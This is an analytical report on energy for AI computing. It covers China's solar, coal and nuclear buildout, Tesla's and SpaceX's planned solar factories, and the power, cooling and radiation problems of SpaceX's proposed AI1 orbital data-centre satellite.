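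Nuclear construction has benefited from similar coordination. China builds reactors of the same design in batches of six to ten and finishes each in about six years, compared with a world average of nine, according to ANI. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that the industry could now build up to 50 reactors at once.

### Why installations fell in 2026

The 2025 record owed much to a deadline. In February 2025 the government announced that new wind and solar projects would lose the old fixed price unless they were finished by June. Developers hurried to connect their panels, and China added 45 GW in April and 93 GW in May, then 14 GW in June, according to Patel (2026), in *Chart*. In May alone it installed more than twice as much solar as the United States did all year. April and May made up 44 percent of the annual total, so 2025 was a poor guide to what China installs in a normal year.

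Under the new system, the government guarantees a price for a limited amount of new capacity through a "contract for difference". The owner sells electricity on the market, and the scheme covers the gap between the market price and an agreed "strike price". So far, strike prices have been far lower than the old fixed prices. Projects without such a contract have to find their own buyers.

Installations then fell by more than half, from 240 GW in the first nine months of 2025 to 111 GW in the same months of 2026, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). Another 13 GW in October brought the ten-month total to about 124 GW and China's overall solar capacity to 1.33 terawatts (*Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2026). If the last quarter of 2026 matches the 75 GW of the last quarter of 2025, the year's total will be about 186 GW. Those panels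 would produce an average of 37 to 47 GW by Musk's rule, or 30 GW at 16 percent of capacity.

David Fishman of the energy consultancy Lantau Group told Patel that solar might reach 120 GW for the year, a figure China passed in October. China now looks able to reach only the lower end of CPIA's forecast of 180 to 240 GW. Fishman thinks developers and banks are still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed income, and he rejects the explanation that China has lost interest in solar. The recovery late in the year supports his view, but the slump lasted most of a year, which suggests that many of the earlier projects were profitable only at the guaranteed price.

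Other sources of power have made up some of the difference. China's wind capacity grew from 640 GW at the end of 2025 to 710 GW at the end of October, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Wind and solar together grew by about 194 GW in those ten months, nearly reaching the government's full-year target of 200 GW, which Fishman had called difficult in June.

Kant writes that China could add more than 3.4 terawatts of generating capacity over five years, or 680 GW a year. That now looks too high, since China added about 540 GW from all sources in 2025, its record year, and only about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026.

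### Wasted sunshine and the role of coal

The change in pricing also exposed developers to the midday surplus of solar power, a problem that fixed prices had hidden from them. Solar panels in the same region all produce most of their electricity around noon. When supply exceeds what local customers can use and power lines can carry elsewhere, the grid operator orders some solar farms to reduce their output, which is called curtailment, and the electricity they could have produced is lost. Even before that point, the surplus pushes down the market price. A new solar farm therefore receives the lowest prices when it produces the most electricity, and each additional farm lowers those prices further.

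China has accepted wasting more solar and wind power so that it can keep building. In 2024 its cabinet, the State Council, let the regions with the best sun and wind curtail up to 10 percent of their output, where officials had previously aimed for no more than 5. This can be sensible, because a line big enough to carry all the power generated on the sunniest day of the year would be nearly empty the rest of the time. But more curtailment means capacity figures increasingly overstate what new panels contribute. Yang Biqing of the think tank Ember told Patel that officials are now concentrating on fitting existing generation into the grid.

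According to Yicai's figures, the average Chinese power plant produced as much electricity from January to October 2026 as it would in 2,406 hours at full output, or about a third of that period. That was 214 hours fewer than a year earlier. Some of the fall is due to new solar farms, which lower the average, but it also suggests that China has plants that could produce more if customers wanted it.

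Most of those plants burn coal. In July 2026 solar passed coal as China's largest source by capacity, with 1,286 GW against 1,285 GW, according to Yicai Global's *China's Solar Power Capacity Soars 40,000-Fold in 16 Years* (2026). But coal generated far more electricity than solar in 2025. Science and Technology Daily reports that nuclear plants produced 4.6 percent of China's electricity that year and 11.4 percent of its non-fossil electricity. Non-fossil sources therefore supplied about 40 percent of the total, and fossil fuels, nearly all of it coal, supplied about 60 percent. Rogelberg was wrong to write that China relies primarily on solar power.

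China's thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, also rose 6 percent in 2025 to just over 1,500 GW (Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026)), an increase of roughly 85 GW. American power companies added 53 GW of capacity of all kinds that year. Chinese officials increasingly describe thermal plants as a backup for wind and solar, so the plants may run for fewer hours even as their number grows.

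For AI, these new coal plants may matter more than the solar panels Musk praised. Data centers need power even on windless winter evenings, when solar farms produce none. If planners can count on 80 percent of the new thermal capacity at such times, as they do with American gas plants, China added about 68 GW of dependable thermal power in one year. SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States adds barely 15 GW a year from all sources. The coal plants are therefore the part of China's buildout that best supports Musk's argument, although he didn't mention them and they produce heavy pollution and carbon emissions.

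### Is China really an exception?

China has far more electricity than its AI chips need. It used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to S&P Global, an average of at least 1,140 GW. Epoch AI's higher estimate of the power needed for all AI chips sold worldwide through 2025, including those of the Chinese company Huawei, is about 30 GW. Since 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, China can have at most 28 percent. Chips providing that entire share would need about 8 GW, or somewhat more because Chinese chips are less efficient. That is less than 1 percent of the country's electricity use and a fraction of what the solar panels it installed in 2025 produce.

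Kant cites a BloombergNEF forecast that data centers will account for 38 percent of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, but only 6 percent of the growth in China. In 2030, they would use almost 7 percent of American power and 2 percent of Chinese power. At today's consumption, those shares equal about 35 GW in the United States and 23 GW in China, even though China's electricity system is more than twice as large.

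Even with a national surplus, some sites can lack power. A data center in Shanghai can't use electricity from a desert solar farm without a transmission line between them. But much AI work can be done far from its users, so China can build data centers near the power supply if it has the computers to fill them. Since 2022, a national program has steered data centers towards inland provinces with cheap land and power.

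Advanced chips are harder for China to obtain. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the rules several times since. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of the machines used to make such chips. TSMC prints its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows very fine patterns. Chinese factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so they make fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The lack of foreign high-bandwidth memory is another obstacle.

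Chinese companies partly compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 of the company's own chips in a single system. It draws several times as much electricity as Nvidia's comparable rack, which has 72 GB200-generation chips. China has enough power to meet this extra demand, which would be a serious drawback in a country short of electricity.

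Cheap electricity could offset most of the added cost of running China's less efficient chips. Leading American data centers spend $10 on chips for every $1 on power, according to Epoch. If Chinese chips cost the same for a given amount of computing but use 2.5 times as much electricity, the total rises from $11 to $12.50, or 14 percent. If Chinese power is also half the price, the total is $11.25, only 2 percent more than in the United States.

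China's solar buildout can't supply the chips. If a Chinese chip does one-third of the work of an Nvidia chip, matching a data center of 100,000 Nvidia chips takes 300,000 Chinese ones, and the factories that make them are short of good machines and memory. Free electricity would save a Chinese company at most about a tenth of its costs, and would not let those factories make more chips.

Kant suggests more efficient models as another way around the shortage. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, reduced the calculations they need by activating only the relevant parts for each query. Kant argues that such efficiency can partly make up for limited hardware and that countries now have less need to stockpile chips. Demand for chips has not weakened, however. Better algorithms do help China, but American developers can use the same methods on many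 more chips, so the gap may not close.

Musk was right to exempt China from his forecast, though his figures were wrong and he left out half of the explanation. China is unlikely to have more chips than it can turn on, partly because it has so much electricity and partly because it has so few advanced chips. Chips were almost certainly the limit there in 2026, because another million good processors would have added a lot of computing, while another 10 GW of power plants would have added very little.

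That could change quickly if Washington relaxed its controls or Chinese factories improved. The chips sold in the United States in 2026 need 10 to 22 GW. China could power the same number with 1 to 2 percent of its electricity supply, and its partly idle coal plants could provide most of that before any new plants opened. New plants would also cost less than the chips they power. The eight reactors approved in July will cost about $24 billion, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt, while the Nvidia chips that use a gigawatt cost at least $12.5 billion.

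## The plan for Tesla and SpaceX solar factories

Musk wants to reproduce part of China's solar industry in Texas. At Davos he said that Tesla and SpaceX were working separately towards 100 GW a year of American solar manufacturing, and that this would take about three years, or until around January 2029. The goal is roughly 300 times the capacity of Tesla's existing factory in Buffalo, New York, which can assemble a little over 300 MW of panels a year, according to Construction Dive (2026).

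pv magazine USA noted that Musk's wording left it unclear whether Tesla and SpaceX are each to reach 100 GW or to reach it together. Construction Dive describes a combined goal. However, StratNews Global's *Tesla Eyes $2.9B China Equipment Deal To Power U.S. Solar Push* reports that Tesla's job advertisements give 100 GW as a target for Tesla alone, to be met by the end of 2028 with factories that start "from raw materials", which suggests 100 GW each. SpaceX also hopes to launch 100 GW of AI satellites a year by about 2030. If the 100 GW goal is combined, those satellites would use all the cells and leave none for panels on the ground.

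Even on the smaller reading, the plan is very large by American standards. The government's November figures imply that the country will install about 31 GW of solar in 2026. By early 2025, American factories could assemble more than 50 GW of modules a year, but they depended heavily on imported cells. In 2024, countries outside China could together make only 46 GW of wafers a year.

### Could a 100-mile square power the country?

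Musk justified the plan partly by arguing that solar needs little land. Panels that meet the average U.S. electricity demand of 500 GW would cover less than half of his 100-mile square, which is about 0.3 percent of the country's area.

Real solar farms also need gaps between rows of panels so that the rows don't shade each other. Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger measured more than 700 American plants in a 2022 study, *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*. The median plant with fixed panels had about 86 MW of capacity per square kilometre. Plants whose panels turn to follow the sun had 59 MW per square kilometre because their rows are further apart, although each panel produces more electricity.

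| Layout of the square | Capacity | Capacity factor | Average output | Share of US use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking panels, typical US site | 1,540 GW | 19% | 290 GW | 58% |
| Fixed panels, typical US site | 2,240 GW | 15% | 330 GW | 65% |
| Tracking panels, sunny desert | 1,540 GW | 25% | 385 GW | 77% |
| Fixed panels, sunny desert | 2,240 GW | 20% | 450 GW | 90% |

The first two rows use the output the Bolingers found, and the last two use Musk's rule of thumb, which suits Utah, Nevada and New Mexico, the places he named. Panels have also become more efficient since the study's data ended in 2019, which would bring the last row to about 100 percent. Musk's claim is therefore right for tightly packed panels in a desert. In the least favourable case, the square would need to be 132 miles on each side, which is still less than half a percent of the country's area.

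Storage is a much bigger problem than land. To power the whole country for fourteen hours a night, batteries would have to hold 7,000 gigawatt-hours, about 1,200 times what xAI is installing at Colossus 2. Batteries also lose some of the energy they store, so the square would need perhaps 8 percent more panels. Winter is harder still, because a solar plant in the Southwest whose panels track the sun produces only about half as much in December as in June. The country would need far more panels than if output were steady all year, or other power plants for the winter.

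At 100 GW a year, the new factories would need 15 to 22 years to make enough panels to fill the square, based on the figures in the table.

### What tariffs add to the price

At Davos, Musk complained that American tariffs made solar power artificially expensive. Tariffs do raise the price, but they are only one of the barriers that keep Chinese panels out.

The United States charges a 50 percent duty on Chinese solar products under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* says two other measures do more to keep them out. Anti-circumvention rulings extend the duties on Chinese goods to panels that Chinese-linked companies make in Southeast Asia. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which would still apply if the tariffs were cancelled, lets customs officers hold shipments if the importer can't document the supply chain.

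Rogelberg reported that separate duties on panels and cells from Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia reach 3,500 percent. The highest rate applies to Cambodian producers that stopped cooperating with the investigation, while some Malaysian exporters pay about 15 percent. The duties combine an anti-dumping duty, which makes up the difference between the import price and what officials consider a fair price, and a countervailing duty, which cancels out foreign subsidies.

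In 2025, panels cost roughly 25 to 30 cents per watt in the United States and about 10 cents on the world market. Most of the cost of a large American solar farm is land, labour, steel and grid equipment, so the gap of 15 to 20 cents adds only about 15 percent. The gap matters less to an AI company. By Musk's rule, a data center that draws 1 GW needs 4 to 5 GW of panels, so the gap adds $600 million to $1 billion, while the chips cost at least $12.5 billion.

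Defenders of the duties have a reasonable case. The US International Trade Commission found that imports from the four Southeast Asian countries were hurting American manufacturers. Chinese factories have sold panels at a loss for years, and even an efficient American company can't compete with that for long. If it closes, its customers depend on China for their power equipment. On the other side, Rogelberg cites an October 2025 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that solar tariffs had raised energy costs, slowed solar adoption and reduced installation jobs.

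Musk's position is awkward because the tariffs he criticises would protect his factories. Without the tariffs, Tesla would have to compete with Chinese panels that sell for 10 cents a watt.

President Trump also froze approvals for major wind and solar projects on land, which put thousands of megawatts on hold, according to BusinessWorld. His administration has cut subsidies for renewable energy as well. If Tesla made 100 GW of panels a year, American developers would have to install about three times as much solar as they do now to use them all, even if they bought no other panels.

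### What it takes to make a panel

The American solar industry is weakest in the middle of the production chain. At the start, refiners turn silicon into a gas, distil out the impurities and let the purified silicon settle on hot rods. The United States has a few plants that make this material, called polysilicon. Crystal growers then melt the polysilicon at more than 1,400°C and slowly pull out an ingot, a single crystal at least as long as a person. Diamond-coated wires slice the ingot into wafers about as thick as a sheet of paper.

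To turn a wafer into a cell, manufacturers add traces of other elements so that electrons freed by sunlight flow in one direction. They then apply a coating that reduces reflection and print fine metal lines to collect the current. Last, workers and robots connect dozens of cells and seal them under glass. Most American "solar manufacturing" is this last step, done with cells from Asia, according to Electrek's *Tesla files for $10.1B ‘Project Crystal Sun’ solar factory in Texas* (2026). China has 80 to 95 percent of the world's capacity, depending on the step (REN21, 2026).

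In July Tesla told investors that its own operation would run "all the way from silicon refinement to producing the solar cell", S&P Global reported. But Tesla's application for tax relief in Texas that month, for a plant it calls Project Crystal Sun, lists equipment for making ingots, wafers and cells but none for refining polysilicon. Panels need about two grams of polysilicon per watt, so making 100 GW of them a year would take about 200,000 tonnes, several times what American refineries can produce. Tesla would have to build a refinery elsewhere or buy most of its polysilicon abroad.

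The application gives the plant's cost as $10.1 billion and its permanent staff as 9,712, but doesn't give its capacity. The Korean-owned company Qcells planned a comparable ingot-to-module factory in Cartersville, Georgia, to produce 3.3 GW a year with some 2,000 workers, at a cost of about $2.3 billion. At the same ratios, Tesla's budget would buy about 14 GW of annual capacity, and its staff could run about 16 GW. Reaching 100 GW would take about $70 billion and 60,000 workers.

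Tesla could do considerably better with newer machines, more automation and a much larger site. Reported Chinese equipment orders, described below, suggest a cost of only about $60 million per gigawatt for some of the machinery. At that price, the $8.6 billion Tesla has budgeted for equipment could buy much of what it needs for 100 GW. A capacity in the tens of gigawatts seems most plausible, but Tesla hasn't confirmed any figure.

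The factories would also need a lot of electricity. The whole process takes very roughly a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per watt of panel, about half of it for polysilicon. Making 100 GW of panels a year would therefore require nearly 3 GW around the clock, as much as three of the largest data centers use. The panels would generate that energy within six to eight weeks of installation, but the factories would need a power supply first.

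### Four sites and their progress

| Site | Company | Planned output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, New York | Tesla | Just over 0.3 GW a year of panels | Operating |
| Brookshire, Texas | Tesla | Panels; capacity not disclosed | Reported under construction in May 2026 |
| Fort Bend County, Texas (Crystal Sun) | Tesla | Cells and panels; capacity not disclosed | Site not final in October 2026 |
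| Bastrop, Texas | SpaceX | 10 GW a year of cells for satellites | Under construction in June 2026 |

The Buffalo factory's record is a reason for caution. SolarCity, which Tesla bought in 2016, planned for the factory to make about 1 GW of panels a year (Electrek puts the goal at 10 GW), but output has never come close. Tesla's Solar Roof, a system of roof tiles that generate power, remained an expensive niche product. Tesla dropped it in August 2026 in favour of ordinary panels, according to Canary Media's *Tesla ditches solar roof*.

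Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) is building its giant solar panel factory in Houston*, citing an unnamed source, that the Brookshire factory would share a site with a Megapack battery plant. Tesla confirmed in its second-quarter update that site selection, construction and equipment buying for solar had "progressed", but did not say where or how far.

Crystal Sun, the larger project, would be the biggest single-site investment in American solar manufacturing, according to PV Tech's *Tesla plans US$10.1 billion vertically integrated solar cell plant in Texas*. Tesla wants to build it on part of a 3,050-acre property near Richmond, southwest of Houston, but said in its application that it was also considering a site in another state. At that point, it had not applied for permits for the Texas site.

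The local school district approved its part of the tax relief in September, and on 22 October the county commissioners voted 4–0 for agreements that could reduce taxes on the plant's equipment for up to 35 years. The next day, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Tesla's $10B solar factory could get 35 years of tax breaks* that Tesla still had not committed to Texas. Electrek advises treating the cost and job numbers as a negotiating position, since companies often file such applications to make local governments compete, and many never build the plants.

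Federal subsidies are worth far more than the local ones. Tesla's consultants estimated that the plant would owe $1.1 billion in property taxes over 38 years without tax relief. The federal 45X credit pays about 16 cents per watt to a company that makes its own wafers, cells and modules. At 100 GW a year, that would be $16 billion annually, more than the cost of the plant. Another federal credit, 48D, covers 35 percent of the cost of wafer factories, but only if construction starts by the end of 2026, so Tesla has a strong reason to start building somewhere by then.

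The 45X credit starts to shrink in 2030 and ends after 2032, before Tesla expects to have the plant fully staffed. Tesla plans to begin commercial production in the first quarter of 2029 with about 1,900 workers and reach its full staff in 2033. The staff grows by the same number each year, which looks more like a consultant's assumption than a detailed plan. But if output grows at a similar pace, the plant will be far below full production in January 2029, when Musk's three-year timeline ends.

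Spending has also been slower than Musk suggested. In January he told investors to expect a "very significant increase" in Tesla's capital spending. In October the company lowered its 2026 forecast from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, according to *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026). Nothing ties the cut to solar in particular, but Tesla had planned to spend $2.3 billion on Crystal Sun in 2026 and had no final site in late October, so much of that spending has probably slipped to 2027. *How Tesla's $10 Billion Factory Could Transform US Solar Production* (Sayers, 2026) still described the factory as a plan in mid-November.

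Solar factories can be built quickly once the decisions are made. T1 Energy, a smaller company, registered a $425 million solar cell factory in Rockdale, Texas, with construction scheduled from May 2026 to May 2027 (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026)).

### The machines come from China

Tesla's deadline depends heavily on Chinese equipment. The world's ten largest suppliers of machines for making solar cells are all Chinese, according to Invezz's *China in talks to restrict solar equipment exports to US* (2026). The Swiss company Meyer Burger, once a leading Western supplier, went bankrupt in 2025. The United States exempts solar-cell manufacturing machines from its tariffs because buyers have few alternatives (investingLive, 2026).

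In March 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla was negotiating to buy about $2.9 billion of solar equipment from several Chinese companies. The likely main supplier was Suzhou Maxwell Technologies (Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) reportedly in talks to buy $2.9B in Chinese solar equipment* (2026)). Maxwell is known for machines that make heterojunction cells, in which very thin layers of a second form of silicon cover both sides of the wafer. These layers reduce the number of freed electrons lost at the surface, so the cell produces more power. Tesla wanted the equipment delivered to Texas by autumn, but some machines needed Chinese export licences, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

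Within weeks, Chinese officials were discussing whether to restrict such exports to the United States. In April, Reuters could not establish which products the rules would cover, and other companies bidding for Tesla's order were still negotiating and shipping equipment. Kim (2026) wrote in *Beyond Rare Earths* that by June the Washington Post described solar machinery as part of a wider tightening of Chinese export controls. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the government had blocked Maxwell from exporting its high-end machines to Tesla.

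The restrictions could affect a 10 GW order Chinese suppliers had already accepted and another 40 GW under discussion, according to TaiyangNews' *Solar Trade In Focus As China & EU Weigh New Curbs*. Both are rumoured to be linked to Tesla. If they are the purchase Reuters described, the machines cost about $58 million per gigawatt, and Tesla was seeking enough equipment for half of its goal.

A block on Maxwell alone wouldn't end the plan, because Tesla could buy equipment from other Chinese firms for more common cell designs, which are only slightly less efficient. A Chinese ban on exporting any such equipment to the United States, similar to US restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China, would be much more serious because Western and Japanese suppliers would need years to expand.

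### Cells for orbit

SpaceX appears to be ahead of Tesla, but its cells are for satellites. In May it was well into building a million-square-foot solar cell factory near Austin, according to Cooke (2026). Permit filings for the Bastrop site describe two floors that would each make 5 GW of cells a year (Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026)). The factory is part of Gigasat, a complex where SpaceX plans to make everything from silicon ingots to finished AI satellites. Musk said in June that the solar buildings were under construction (Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026)).

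A ground panel is mostly glass and aluminium, which protect it from hail and rain for 30 years. A satellite's solar array has to be light enough to launch and has to withstand radiation. The two products can therefore share wafers and some cell designs but need different final assembly. Tesla wrote in its Texas application that Crystal Sun's output would go to solar farms, businesses and homes. But Internet Info Agency reported in March that Tesla's new capacity was mainly for its own operations and SpaceX's satellites.

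SpaceX's 10 GW factory is the only part of the 100 GW Musk promised that has both a published capacity and a confirmed construction site, and none of its output would add electricity on the ground. That output would be enough for the 10 GW of satellites a year that Musk hopes to reach around the end of 2028, but the 100 GW a year he mentioned for 2029 or 2030 would need ten such factories. By early December 2026, neither company had announced any output from its new plants, and Tesla's production was still limited to what its Buffalo plant could assemble.

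## How a satellite would power and cool AI chips

SpaceX is building its Texas solar cell factory to supply its AI1 satellites. AI1 is the first design for Starmind, a planned constellation of up to one million AI satellites. Musk showed a draft of AI1 on 8 June 2026. At Davos he had said that a solar panel yields five times as much energy in space as on the ground, and that a satellite would have "a very efficient cooling system", according to pv magazine's *Musk at WEF*. SpaceX has published enough about AI1 to test both claims.

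### What AI1 would carry

AI1 would orbit at about 600 kilometres, and its solar panels would span 70 metres, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747-8, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). Musk describes it as a rack of computing in space. An Nvidia GB300 rack holds 72 chips and needs about 155 kilowatts, based on the 2.15 kilowatts of IT power per chip that Epoch's figures imply for Colossus 2. Lasers would connect AI1 to other satellites, including SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which can pass its results to Earth.

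Reports give AI1's power as either 120 or 150 kilowatts, and both figures come from SpaceX. Musk spoke of "150kW peak, 120kW sustained". Ian Dahl, the company's director of satellite engineering, called 150 kilowatts peak power and 120 "average compute", and said experience at xAI had shown that the design could support that average. So AI1 should draw at most 150 kilowatts at any moment, and its chips should use 120 on average.

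SpaceX seems to have sized the solar array and radiator for the peak of 150 kilowatts. It expects 250 watts from each square metre of array, so it needs 600 square metres, somewhat more than a basketball court. AI1's radiator, a panel that sheds heat as infrared light, is 110 square metres. At the planned 1,400 watts per square metre, it could shed 154 kilowatts.

Matching the 1,246 MW that Epoch estimates for Colossus 2 would take about 8,300 of these satellites.

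### Five times as much energy per panel

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. On the ground it reaches about 1,000 watts per square metre around noon under a clear sky, the level at which manufacturers rate their panels. A panel in orbit can therefore produce about 1.36 times its rated output.

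A solar panel in orbit can also generate power almost all the time if the satellite flies in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge turns the plane of the orbit once a year, so the panels keep facing the Sun. American solar farms average about 25 percent of their maximum output, so a panel in orbit would produce about 5.4 times as much as one on the ground (1.36 divided by 0.25), slightly better than Musk said.

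AI1's design almost exactly matches Musk's figure. Its array should produce 250 watts per square metre around the clock, about five times the average output of a modern ground panel. The ground panel produces about 200 watts per square metre in full sun, but averages 50 at a capacity factor of 25 percent.

| Panel in orbit | Panel on the ground | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn-dusk orbit | China (capacity factor of 16% at most) | At least 8.5 |
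| Dawn-dusk orbit | Typical US tracking plant, by panel capacity (19%) | 7.2 |
| Dawn-dusk orbit | US solar farms, official figures (25%) | 5.4 |
| Dawn-dusk orbit, after ageing to 75% of original output | US solar farms (25%) | 4.1 |
| Ordinary low orbit, 63% of the time in sunlight | US solar farms (25%) | 3.4 |

Google engineers estimate that a solar panel in orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy as one at middle latitudes on Earth, which fits the upper part of the table (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*).

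The ratio falls furthest in an ordinary low orbit. A satellite at 550 kilometres can spend 36 minutes of every 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. To keep running at 150 kilowatts, it would need 89 kilowatt-hours from batteries on each pass through the shadow, about 5,500 times a year. Batteries wear out quickly if they drain fully that often, so engineers use only part of their capacity. Based on Turyshev's ranges for battery performance, the batteries would weigh between 0.5 and 2.8 tons. SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton implies that the whole of AI1 weighs only about 2.1 tons.

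A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit still spends some time in the Earth's shadow. Turyshev rounds this time to zero, but because the Earth's axis is tilted, his formula yields up to about 20 minutes per orbit for roughly three months of the year at 600 kilometres. AI1 could keep running at average power through the shadow with 40 kilowatt-hours of batteries, less than an electric car carries, or its operators could pause some of the work.

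Panels also lose output in orbit because radiation and repeated temperature swings damage them. Turyshev allows for a loss of 5 to 25 percent by the end of a satellite's life, so the satellite has to launch with more panels than it needs at first.

Musk's figure of "five times" is therefore sound for the orbit he has in mind. Needing less storage may be worth more than needing fewer panels, because panels are cheap compared with AI chips. A 1 GW data center on the ground, running only on solar power, would need 4 to 5 GW of panels and at least 14 GWh of batteries. The same computers in a dawn-dusk orbit would need about 0.7 GW of panels (as rated on the ground) and very little storage.

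### How a radiator works in a vacuum

Musk argued for cooling chips in space because it is very cold there, about 3 degrees above absolute zero in the shade. The low temperature helps much less than it seems to. On Earth, a hot chip passes its heat to air or water, which moves away and is replaced by cooler air or water. A vacuum has nothing to carry the heat, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. "In space, there's no convection, there's just radiation," Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March, according to TechBriefly's *nvidia unveils space computing platforms for orbital data centers* (2026).

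Every warm object gives off infrared light. The power it radiates is

P = εσAT⁴

where:

- P is the power in watts;
- ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the surface radiates (0.9 is typical of a good radiator);
- σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power;
- A is the radiating area in square metres;
- T is the temperature in kelvins, which is degrees Celsius plus 273.

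The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a panel 10 percent hotter in kelvins sheds 46 percent more heat. The size of the radiator therefore depends mainly on how hot it can run.

AI1's radiator stands edge-on to the Sun, so it catches little sunlight and can radiate from both faces, which total 220 square metres. To shed 150 kilowatts, it has to radiate 682 watts per square metre. Setting this equal to εσT⁴ gives a temperature of 340 kelvins, or 67 °C. If only one face worked, the panel would have to run at 131 °C, which is too hot for the chips it cools.

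| Heat to shed | Temperature, both faces | Temperature, one face |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (AI1's average) | 48 °C | 109 °C |
| 150 kW (AI1's peak) | 67 °C | 131 °C |
| 200 kW | 92 °C | 161 °C |

These temperatures leave out heat that the radiator absorbs from outside. Even if AI1 keeps its radiator edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth, each square metre of surface would absorb about 50 watts of the Earth's infrared radiation, which would raise the peak temperature to about 73 °C. If the radiator were aimed less accurately, and the Sun and the Earth together supplied a fifth of the heat it gives off, it would run at 86 °C.

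Heat flows from the chips to the radiator only if the chips are hotter. The temperature drops at each step, from the chip through its package to a metal plate, then through the coolant and across the panel. If those drops total 20 °C, AI1's chips would run at about 93 °C at peak power and 76 °C at average power, counting the heat radiated by the Earth. Turyshev warns that a radiator at 77 °C already leaves little margin, because fast processors need to stay well below the temperature that destroys them to work efficiently and last.

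Engineers can reduce the temperature drop in the coolant loop by pumping faster, but the pumps then use more power, which becomes heat. If the coolant were water and warmed by 10 degrees as it passed the chips, AI1's pumps would have to move 3.6 litres a second.

AI1's radiator is small compared with the one in Turyshev's example satellite, which has 2,500 square metres for each megawatt of computing. At that ratio, a 150-kilowatt satellite would have 375 square metres, while AI1 has 220, counting both faces. SpaceX probably plans to run the radiator hotter or expects it to absorb less heat from outside. Both are reasonable, but they leave little margin at peak power.

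Dust and debris can puncture a radiator, and a single hole can drain a coolant loop. The expected number of punctures grows with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. A design that averages one puncture over its life has a 37 percent chance of avoiding punctures entirely. Designers therefore divide large radiators into sections that valves can shut off. AI1 has redundant pumping loops, which should help.

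"Very efficient" is fair if it means that the system needs no water and little electricity, but it is misleading about size. Each chiller that SemiAnalysis counted at Colossus 2 removes about 1.7 MW of heat, as much as eleven AI1 radiators with a combined area of more than 1,200 square metres. Still, physics does not rule AI1 out, although critics sometimes say that cooling in a vacuum is impossible. Its 110-square-metre radiator is large for one rack but much smaller than the satellite's solar array.

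Some engineers would do without a separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading chips across the back of the solar panels, so that each panel sheds the heat of its own chips. A flat panel that absorbs and emits equally well settles at about 58 °C in full sunlight, including the heat from any electricity its chips use. The design needs no pumps or long power cables, but in a single 16 MW satellite, chips that need to exchange data quickly would be scattered across thousands of panels. *Space-CIM* (2026) instead uses chips that calculate inside their memory and so waste less power on moving data.

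### Radiation damage

The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field shield computers on the ground from most of the fast particles in space. Over years in orbit, protons and heavier particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, until its transistors stop working properly. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1, without doing lasting damage.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both effects for Project Suncatcher, Google's research on AI satellites. They ran one of Google's Trillium TPUs and its host computer in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They expected a chip in a dawn-dusk orbit, with shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The TPU's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but the rest of the chip still worked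 at 15,000, the highest dose they tried.

This is encouraging, but the margin depends on the shielding. Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5,000 rad in a similar orbit behind only a few millimetres of aluminium. That is more than twice the dose at which the TPU's memory began to behave irregularly. Aluminium 10 millimetres thick weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so shielding a more compact computer adds less weight.

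Flipped bits are a harder problem because some of them go unnoticed. The TPU made one silent error, a wrong result with no warning, per 17 rad or so. A chip receiving 150 rad a year would therefore make about nine such errors annually. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip answering one query a second would get about one in three million wrong for this reason. Language models make far more mistakes than that for other reasons, so most users wouldn't notice.

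Training is more vulnerable, because thousands of chips work on one model and an error in one can spread to the rest. Google's engineers left the effect on training for further study, but their results allow a rough estimate. Besides the silent errors, the memory produced one error per 44 rad that it could detect but not correct, and each of these stopped the program.

| Chips working together | Silent errors | Program stops |
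|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 a year | 3 to 4 a year |
| 72 (one rack) | Almost 2 a day | One every 36 hours |
| 100,000 | One every 36 seconds | One every 90 seconds |

A single rack that saved its work every hour would lose half an hour per stop on average, or only about 1.4 percent of its time. A system of 100,000 chips that saved every hour would make almost no progress. Engineers would need chips with better error correction, or software that drops a faulty chip and keeps running. The estimate assumes that other chips fail as often as this TPU did, but Nvidia's may fail more or less often.

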